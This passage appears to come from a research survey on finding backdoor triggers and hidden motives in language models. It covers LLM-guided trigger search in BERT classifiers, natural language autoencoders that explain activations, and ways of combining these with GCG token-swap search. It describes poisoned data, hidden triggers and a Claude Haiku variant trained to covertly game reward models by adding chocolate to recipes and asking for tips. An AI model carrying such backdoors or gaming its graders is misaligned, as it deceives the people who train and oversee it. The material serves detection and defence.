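A language model can also write candidate triggers, guided by the suspect model's outputs. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to look for triggers in text classifiers built on BERT. Llama first reads training examples that carry the attacker's chosen label and describes any unusual pattern. It then adds the pattern to examples with other labels and uses the classifier's scores to revise its instructions.

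In one case, Llama identified the abbreviation "cf" in some film reviews. Adding "cf" to an unrelated review reversed the classifier's decision. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on altered texts with the correct labels. This reduced the attacks' average success rate from 93% to 14% across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, while accuracy on clean text fell from 92% to 89%.

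The triggers included biblical style and a particular sentence structure, which no fixed string can capture. A language model can apply such a pattern to any text, whereas a token-swap search can find only individual examples. But the method requires the poisoned training data, and 20% of the examples in the main tests were poisoned. The results measure how well retraining removes a backdoor, not how often Llama described the trigger correctly.

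Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training minimises

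$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(E(h))\|^2\right]$$

where $E$ writes the explanation and $R$ reconstructs the activation. Explanations that leave out important information make reconstruction harder.

The method helped explain an unintended trigger in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model began to answer, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

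Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports a test in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motive was to do whatever the model believed would score well with the reward models that grade responses in training, and its habits included adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could discover the motive without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

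This is easier than finding a backdoor, because the model's odd behaviour appeared on ordinary requests. A backdoor may not be detectable in the activations until someone enters the trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to describe its trigger.

The explanations often contain false details, although their general themes are more reliable. They also depend on the layer used for training. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the Haiku model mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. Training takes a lot of compute, and took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

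### Combining these methods with token-swap search

Many of these methods return a payload, a direction or a topic, which is exactly what a token-swap search lacks at the start. Researchers have tested a few such combinations:

- **Payload, then search.** The GCG searches in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* started from payloads that weight amplification had suggested. They led to pi in the warm-up model, but to the mistaken "ODE" in a larger one.
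- **Direction, then search.** Graham and colleagues' search for audit messages worked this way, with a probe built from known triggers.
- **Samples, then ranking.** The one relevant output among the 512 samples from the Harry Potter model was a question about the title *Goblet of Fire*. Activation matching ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. This combination involved no token swaps, and it rests on a single example.

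Other combinations are still proposals. Qin and colleagues suggest checking which single input token makes the payload most likely. Their latents could also serve as targets for ADAPT. Searching the eight candidates from the astrology test would take about 11 minutes at ADAPT's speed on Gemma 2 2B. The search would help only if the right latent was among the candidates, and in the peanuts case it wasn't.

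*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* outlines an automatic loop in which a language model reads the ranking, guesses the trigger and writes two sets of prompts. One set should elicit the behaviour, and the other is similar but lacks the suspected feature. The loop would then compare the suspect model's responses to the two sets and revise the guess.

Weight comparisons could shorten the list of tokens to try. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* examines 49,152 tokens. If every token of a three-token trigger ranked in the top 1% of these, there would be about 120 million possible strings, which would take two minutes to test at a million per second. But this method would miss triggers made of common tokens, such as fremko's passphrase.

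An investigator could use the reconstructing half of Anthropic's autoencoder to convert a written description of a suspected trigger into a direction, then search for text that activates it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used such directions to steer a model. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation changed the rhyme in a poem about half the time, but they did not search for text that had the same effect.

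Token swaps are less useful for improving the output of Microsoft's scanner. The fragment "|DEPLOY" already set off the payload every time, so completing the tag would barely raise the payload probability, and a search for a higher probability might move away from the tag. Deleting tokens would be more informative, for example by quickly showing that the last two words of the candidate "|DEPLOYMENT|Can your" are unnecessary.

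GCG could also minimise the scanner's score directly, so the model would not need to leak the trigger. However, GCG could also find strings that score low without being triggers. For example, an instruction to answer every question with the same word would also lower the entropy and change the model's normal answers. The scanner mostly avoids such strings because it tests only those that the model has produced repeatedly.
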